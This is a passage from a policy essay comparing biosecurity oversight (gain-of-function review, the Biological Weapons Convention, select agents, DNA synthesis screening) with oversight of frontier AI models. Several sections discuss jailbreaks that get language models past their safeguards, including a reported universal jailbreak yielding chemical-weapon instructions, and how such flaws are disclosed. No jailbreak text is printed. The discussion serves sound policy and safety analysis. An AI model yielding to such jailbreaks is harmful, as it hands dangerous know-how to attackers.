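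Other critics doubt that another committee is needed. Brenna Doran, an infection control consultant, asks "what specific gap it fills" and who will choose its members (Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026)). Under the 2017 framework, an agency could keep a project away from reviewers by deciding that it did not qualify. The new board addresses this gap because it can audit such decisions. Her question about membership is harder to answer until the government publishes the names.

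Nobody has good figures for the yearly chance that a given experiment will start a pandemic, or for how many lives gain-of-function research has saved. The critics' strongest point is that definitions should be clearer, which would help regardless of which side is right about the rest.

### Weapons, dangerous agents and DNA orders

Separate rules cover weapons and the materials for making them. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975, a month after the Asilomar meeting, and nearly 190 countries have joined it. Members promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins except in types and amounts that peaceful purposes justify. Because the ban depends on purpose, it covers agents that nobody had thought of in 1975, and it lets a vaccine maker keep a virus that a weapons programme could also use.

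The same feature makes cheating hard to prove, and the convention has no inspectors. Negotiations on a verification system collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union kept running Biopreparat, its secret weapons programme, for years after it joined.

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program controls who may hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories must register, accept inspections and submit their staff to government background checks, and breaking the rules can be a crime. These obligations apply regardless of who funds the work. The July 2026 policy leaves them in place, along with export controls. The policy no longer uses lists to judge research, but the programme still relies on one, which makes sense because inspectors need to know which stored samples to check.

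Companies that make DNA to order can also compare an ordered sequence with those of dangerous agents and ask whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces this screening to concern over the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002. Private groups wrote screening software in the mid-2000s, and companies adopted it voluntarily.

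The US government first supported screening with guidance, then with conditions on research funding. Under an April 2024 framework, described in ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, scientists with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that screen. President Trump's May 2025 order called for a new version of that framework too.

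On 5 November 2026, the White House released a national policy for screening orders of synthetic nucleic acids. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the biggest change is that suppliers can no longer rely mainly on declaring their own compliance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set screening standards and verify the organisations that do the screening, and HHS will publish a list of compliant suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

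Very little of this applies yet. NIH issued its guidance on 13 November. According to Harvard Medical School, scientists with federal grants have until 13 July 2027 to start buying synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, and until 11 October 2027 to do the same for DNA-making machines. NIH's earlier screening requirements remain in force until the new system is fully running.

DNA screening has much broader support than the gain-of-function rules. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the technology executives and scientists who asked Congress to require screening and record-keeping, warning that AI could weaken the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of reach. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) attributes the momentum partly to bipartisan agreement on national security and to an industry that wants its practices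 written into law. Companies that already pay for screening have good reason to want a law that makes their competitors pay for it too.

A Senate bill from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar would require screening by every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers, with audits and simulated attacks to test the systems (AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own rules. Hopkins suggests that American requirements may spread screening abroad through economic incentives instead of diplomacy, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell to American customers.

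## Where the comparison with life-science oversight holds and where it fails

AI researchers have borrowed from biology for years, sometimes down to the name. In 2017 a group of them met at Asilomar to agree on principles for their own field, and James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* wants existing habits of restraint to adapt to the risks AI brings. The argument for copying biology's oversight runs roughly like this:

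1. Both fields produce knowledge that people can misuse to do great harm.
2. Reviewers can see the dangerous step coming and examine it first.
3. Nobody can undo a mistaken release, so the review is worth the delay.
4. The reviewers don't benefit from approving the work.
5. The overseer can make people comply.
6. The rules can define what they cover.

Some of these six premises fail for AI, and a few are doubtful even for biology. Anyone who accepts all six should want a review board for AI models, much like the one the US government is setting up for dangerous pathogen research.

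### Old knowledge and new

Biology experiments and AI models both produce knowledge that people can misuse, but usually of different kinds. The bird flu papers of 2011 reported new findings. A language model mostly recombines what others have published, and the main worry is that it will help people who couldn't have used the papers on their own. Biologists' long debate over what to publish does little to address that worry, because the papers are already out. The debate is more relevant to biological design models and to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which both concern new dangers.

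The two fields also differ in how much of the work is risky. Most biology doesn't involve pandemic pathogens, so officials can leave it alone. Every general-purpose language model learns some virology unless its developer filters it out, so oversight can't be limited to a small hazardous subset of models. But only a few companies train the leading models, so a regulator could plausibly examine every one, while no biology board could examine every grant.

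### Can anyone review the dangerous step first?

A biologist's proposal names the organism and the intended change, so other experts can often predict the result. Under its July 2026 policy, the U.S. Government asks whether experts would expect a dangerous outcome, and excludes outcomes that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely".

Nobody can make that kind of forecast from a plan to train a language model. The plan specifies the computing power and data sources, but the developer learns how well the model troubleshoots virology experiments only by testing it after training. Review in AI therefore happens after the work is done, at about the stage when the US advisory board saw the bird flu manuscripts.

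This is less of a problem than it was in 2011, because a tester can measure a finished model's abilities before its public release, whereas a reviewer of proposals has to guess. But by then the company's own staff may already be using the model, and a thief could copy it. With open weights, the dangerous step may also come a year after release, when a stranger fine-tunes the model without any reviewer seeing it.

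Speed is a bigger obstacle. The new biology board aims to answer within 90 days, which a scientist can tolerate on a project that lasts several years. Anthropic published its assessments of Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. A 90-day review of each model would leave several in the queue at once. The government also promises to revisit its biology policy at least every four years, which is about as long as ChatGPT had been public by December 2026. Evaluators with standing access to a company would suit AI better than a committee that considers one application at a time.

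### Recall

A provider can withdraw a hosted model, but no one, including a government, can recall a published virology paper or an open-weight model such as gpt-oss. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that the US government shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak related to hacking.

The biology comparison therefore supports a stricter review before an open release than before a hosted one. It doesn't support skipping review of hosted models, since users keep any dangerous answers they got before a model was shut down.

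### Who reviews, and who benefits

Reviewers in US biology are less independent than the comparison requires. The scientist applying for funding makes the first assessment, and the scientist's own institution sets up the body that checks it. The July 2026 policy bars members of that body from reviewing work in which they have a conflict of interest, and encourages institutions to include local residents, but the institution still benefits if the grant is awarded. Members of the federal board must also confirm that they have no conflicts, but the funding agencies create the board and can reject its advice.

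If self-assessment is a weakness in biology, it should be a worse one in AI, because an AI company has more to lose from a bad result than a university does. The company writes and grades the tests for a model it sells. If the model fails, the company may lose months of revenue from its main product, whereas a university that gives up one pathogen project loses a grant.

In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to the US Senate that AI companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory, independent audits. One signatory, FAR.AI, tests models for developers and governments, so it might gain business from such a law. That is no reason to dismiss the argument, since the same argument led to the creation of a board outside the funding agencies in biology.

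AI has one advantage over biology in independent oversight, which is that outsiders can buy access to a hosted model and attack its safeguards themselves, whereas they can't freely enter a high-containment laboratory and repeat an experiment. This allows independent checks without a regulator, provided that researchers can report what they find.

### Leverage over private money

US rules on dual-use biology research work mainly through federal grants, so they have least force over a private laboratory that takes no federal money. Private investors pay for nearly all frontier AI. Copying the grant rules would therefore give the government influence over university researchers but almost none over the companies that train the largest models.

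Biology rules that apply regardless of funding would be better precedents for legislation. The Federal Select Agent Program, for example, regulates anyone who holds certain pathogens. A comparable rule for AI could require whoever holds the weights of the most capable models to register, accept inspections and meet security standards. This would work well for hosted models, but it could not govern open weights after release, because there would soon be thousands of holders and no list of them.

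Fines are another source of leverage, if they are large enough. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For the same company, that would be $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A company can escape either penalty by staying out of the market, but few would give up California or Europe to avoid safety tests.

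### Lists or outcomes

In July 2026, US biology policy moved from listing dangerous agents to defining dangerous outcomes. AI rules mix the two approaches. Their closest equivalent to a list is a computing threshold. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a number developers can easily check but a poor measure of biological danger. Biological design models fall far below the threshold, so the law doesn't cover the models that might help experts most. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI addressed this with a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

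Defining risky work by its outcome should work better in AI than in biology. The only sure way to find out whether an altered virus spreads more easily is to make it, which creates the danger, so biology reviewers have to argue about what "substantial risk" means without an experiment to settle it. An AI developer can use harmless stand-ins to test whether a model gives novices meaningful help, and can repeat the test on the next model.

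This advantage is partly lost if the developer can move the threshold after seeing the results, or never announces what score would cross it. Anthropic's changes to CB-2 show how that can happen even when the company explains itself publicly. Worked examples would help, as they would in biology, because an outsider could then apply the definition and check whether the developer's answer was reasonable.

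### Information hazards

Reviewers must also decide how to handle dangerous findings. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or possible spread of true information that could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which can also be harmful but which people can at least refute.

*Types of information hazards*, a summary of the paper's categories, includes three that fit research on AI safeguards. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. The exact wording of a jailbreak and the dangerous answer it produces are both data hazards. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, such as the knowledge that a whole type of safeguard has a certain weakness. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that may already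 be known. A headline about chatbots helping with bioweapons can be an attention hazard if it encourages people to try.

Publishing the same facts also lets developers repair a safeguard, and lets governments and customers learn not to rely on it. A rough way to compare the options is

attackers who get through = attackers who learn of the weakness each month × months until repair

Suppose one attacker a month finds a weakness unaided, and 50 a month would learn of it if a researcher published the details. If nobody tells the developer and the weakness lasts a year, 12 attackers get through. If the researcher publishes and the developer repairs it within a week, about 12 still get through. If the researcher reports it privately and the repair takes a month, only one does. These numbers are invented, but private reporting lets the fewest attackers through across a wide range of values, as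 long as the developer acts. If the developer ignores the report, 12 get through, as before, and the researcher can force a repair only by threatening to publish.

### Redaction and coordinated disclosure

Computer security has a system designed for this problem, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software maker first, then waits for an agreed period, typically a few months, while the maker repairs it, before publishing. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports, contacted the affected companies and helped to arrange the timing.

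The US advisory board first recommended publishing the bird flu papers' conclusions but withholding their methods, with no comparable end date. No company can fix people's susceptibility to a virus within a few months, so the details would have stayed dangerous and someone would have had to guard them indefinitely. Secrecy in computer security is easier to maintain because it is short and it is obvious whom to tell.

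*From bugs to bypasses*, which the AI Security Institute wrote with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in September 2025, considers how far the computer security approach can help with AI safeguards. Its advice covers bounty programmes and disclosure programmes, according to Professional Security. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the post broadly welcomes such programmes but warns that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. The post advises developers to define clearly what counts as a success and deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders in, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce.

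In biology that last piece of advice is risky, because a report that lets the developer reproduce a failure immediately would let anyone who stole it do the same, and it may also contain a dangerous answer. The post leaves several harder questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where the model will be used, how to handle a weakness shared by several companies' models, and how public a programme should be.

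Safeguards are also often harder to repair precisely than ordinary software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a machine learning model learns its behaviour from data instead of following logic written by a programmer, so its flaws are often harder to pin down, even when they are easy to exploit. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work and that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute's record supports parts of both views, since developers fixed the flaws its testers reported but the testers kept finding more.

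### Why repair stops at the download

A developer can fix a weakness in a hosted model for every user at once, so publishing the details after the fix does little harm to that model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on such fixes.

A developer that publishes weights can release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it, and attackers will keep the old copy because it has the flaw. In the earlier example, if the model stays useful for two years, 24 attackers find the flaw unaided, and publishing it would raise that to 1,200. Delaying publication of the flaw doesn't help, because the old copies will never be repaired.

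Publishing one more jailbreak for an open-weight model may matter little when people can already fine-tune its refusals away. Secrecy is more useful when a defence still gives some protection. For released weights, a sensible compromise resembles the one the board first proposed for bird flu. Researchers can publish that a safeguard fails and roughly how hard it is to defeat, but leave out the method. The next developer then has the information needed before releasing a model. However, other scientists have trouble checking the claim, an objection that opponents of redaction raised in 2011.

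When a weakness affects both hosted and downloadable models, developers can repair the hosted ones, but people running downloaded copies won't repair theirs. Publishing the weakness after the usual embargo would therefore be safe for the hosted models but permanently unsafe for the downloaded copies.

### Who can report a jailbreak?

Coordinated disclosure requires a company willing to receive the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks, and that both required anyone reporting a biology jailbreak to be accepted into a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids disclosing even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents. Barton-Cooper once emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and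 got only an automated reply.

AI developers grade the severity of the jailbreak reports they receive, often by criteria they don't publish. They also have reasons to understate it, since a successful jailbreak is embarrassing and a written record of a known risk could help someone suing the company. The agreements researchers work under may not clearly allow them to warn another company whose model has the same flaw.

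Anthropic's programme for hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. It requires no confidentiality agreement and allows publication once both sides agree on the timing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the government had just intervened over hacking. They may be right, but secrecy is also easier to justify in biology, because dangerous biological instructions stay useful after the jailbreak is closed, whereas a company can repair a software flaw that a jailbreak exposes.

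Their proposed agreement allows for this. Researchers would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential, but they could warn governments and other affected developers, and could describe the work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. They also want an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC. It would decide who should see what, a job nobody had in 2012, which is why redaction failed then. Both men find jailbreaks professionally and would benefit from easier reporting, but the developers' customers would benefit too.

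### What binds developers in December 2026

| Instrument | What it requires on biological misuse | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' own frameworks | Testing for dangerous capability, and stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold | Voluntary at first, partly enforceable through SB 53 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Assessing and reducing the risk that a model helps someone carry out a biological attack | The Act is law, and the code is one way to comply |
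| California's SB 53 | Publishing a framework for catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, and following it | Law |
| White House accord | Internal controls that cover biosecurity, with internal, external and board-level checks | Voluntary |
| Bills before Congress | Evaluations, with power for the government to block dangerous models | Not law |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is the most demanding on this risk. It applies to the most capable models and lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. Signatories must set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance, show the EU's AI Office how a model compares with that limit before putting it on the market, and hold the model back if the risk is too high. Meta refused to sign, but it must still meet the AI Act's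 underlying duties in some other way.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The model could do so by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a biological weapon, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Large developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risk from using their models internally, according to a California Legislature analysis. Developers must also publish a transparency report before releasing a new frontier model.

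Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the statute's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out risks from publicly accessible information. This exclusion could matter a great deal in biology, where much of a model's value to an attacker may come from combining published papers. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion applies because every piece was public, or that it doesn't because nobody had published the combination. The exclusion requires the information to be available from a source other than an AI model, so a developer can't excuse its own model by showing that a rival's provides the same information.

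Under SB 53, California's new AI law, each developer defines the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law doesn't require developers to reduce the risks they find. The objection is mostly fair, because a developer that promised little could comply without reducing the risk, though one that promised strong biology safeguards would break the law if it dropped them without changing its framework. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers newer laws in New York and Illinois, defends mandatory transparency as the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

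The White House accord of September 2026 names biosecurity and chemical threats among the risks that companies should monitor during training and deployment. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump called it morally binding. Its main addition is that an outside auditor, chosen by the company, should check whether the biology controls work. The government has since set 31 December as the deadline for hiring these auditors. An outside check would have been useful during the 11 months when Anthropic's biology controls were off for contractors.

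Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three federal bills, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, and independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before they are used internally or released, and would require developers to meet government standards. The bills' effect on biological misuse would depend on tests and standards that nobody has written yet. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, and developers would release many more models in that time.

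### Is biology's record a warning?

Biology's record gives reasons to doubt that its oversight is a good model for AI. After two decades of policy on dual-use research, the central definitions still depend on words like "substantial" and "non-trivial", and scientists still make the first judgement about their own work. New rules followed the anthrax letters, the bird flu papers, the laboratory accidents of 2014 and COVID-19, and each set dealt mainly with the event that prompted it. AI companies already have vague thresholds and assess themselves, so copying biology could give those practices official approval without making anyone safer.

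Defenders can reply that scientists agreed to the pause before Asilomar without being forced by a disaster or a law. Universities now have committees, trained safety staff and an expectation that somebody will ask about risk before the work starts. These institutions missed problems, but because they already existed, governments could strengthen them after each failure. DNA screening, for example, grew from voluntary practice into national policy.

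That took about twenty years. AI has moved faster. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, and two years later SB 53 made following such frameworks a legal duty in California. The reply is therefore fairly good on norms, which do seem to become rules if people keep pressing for them. It is weaker on coverage, because fifty years after the first NIH guidelines, biology's rules still have little force over privately funded work. That gap was tolerable in biology because public money pays for so much of the research. A similar initial exemption for private work in AI legislation would leave out almost every frontier model.
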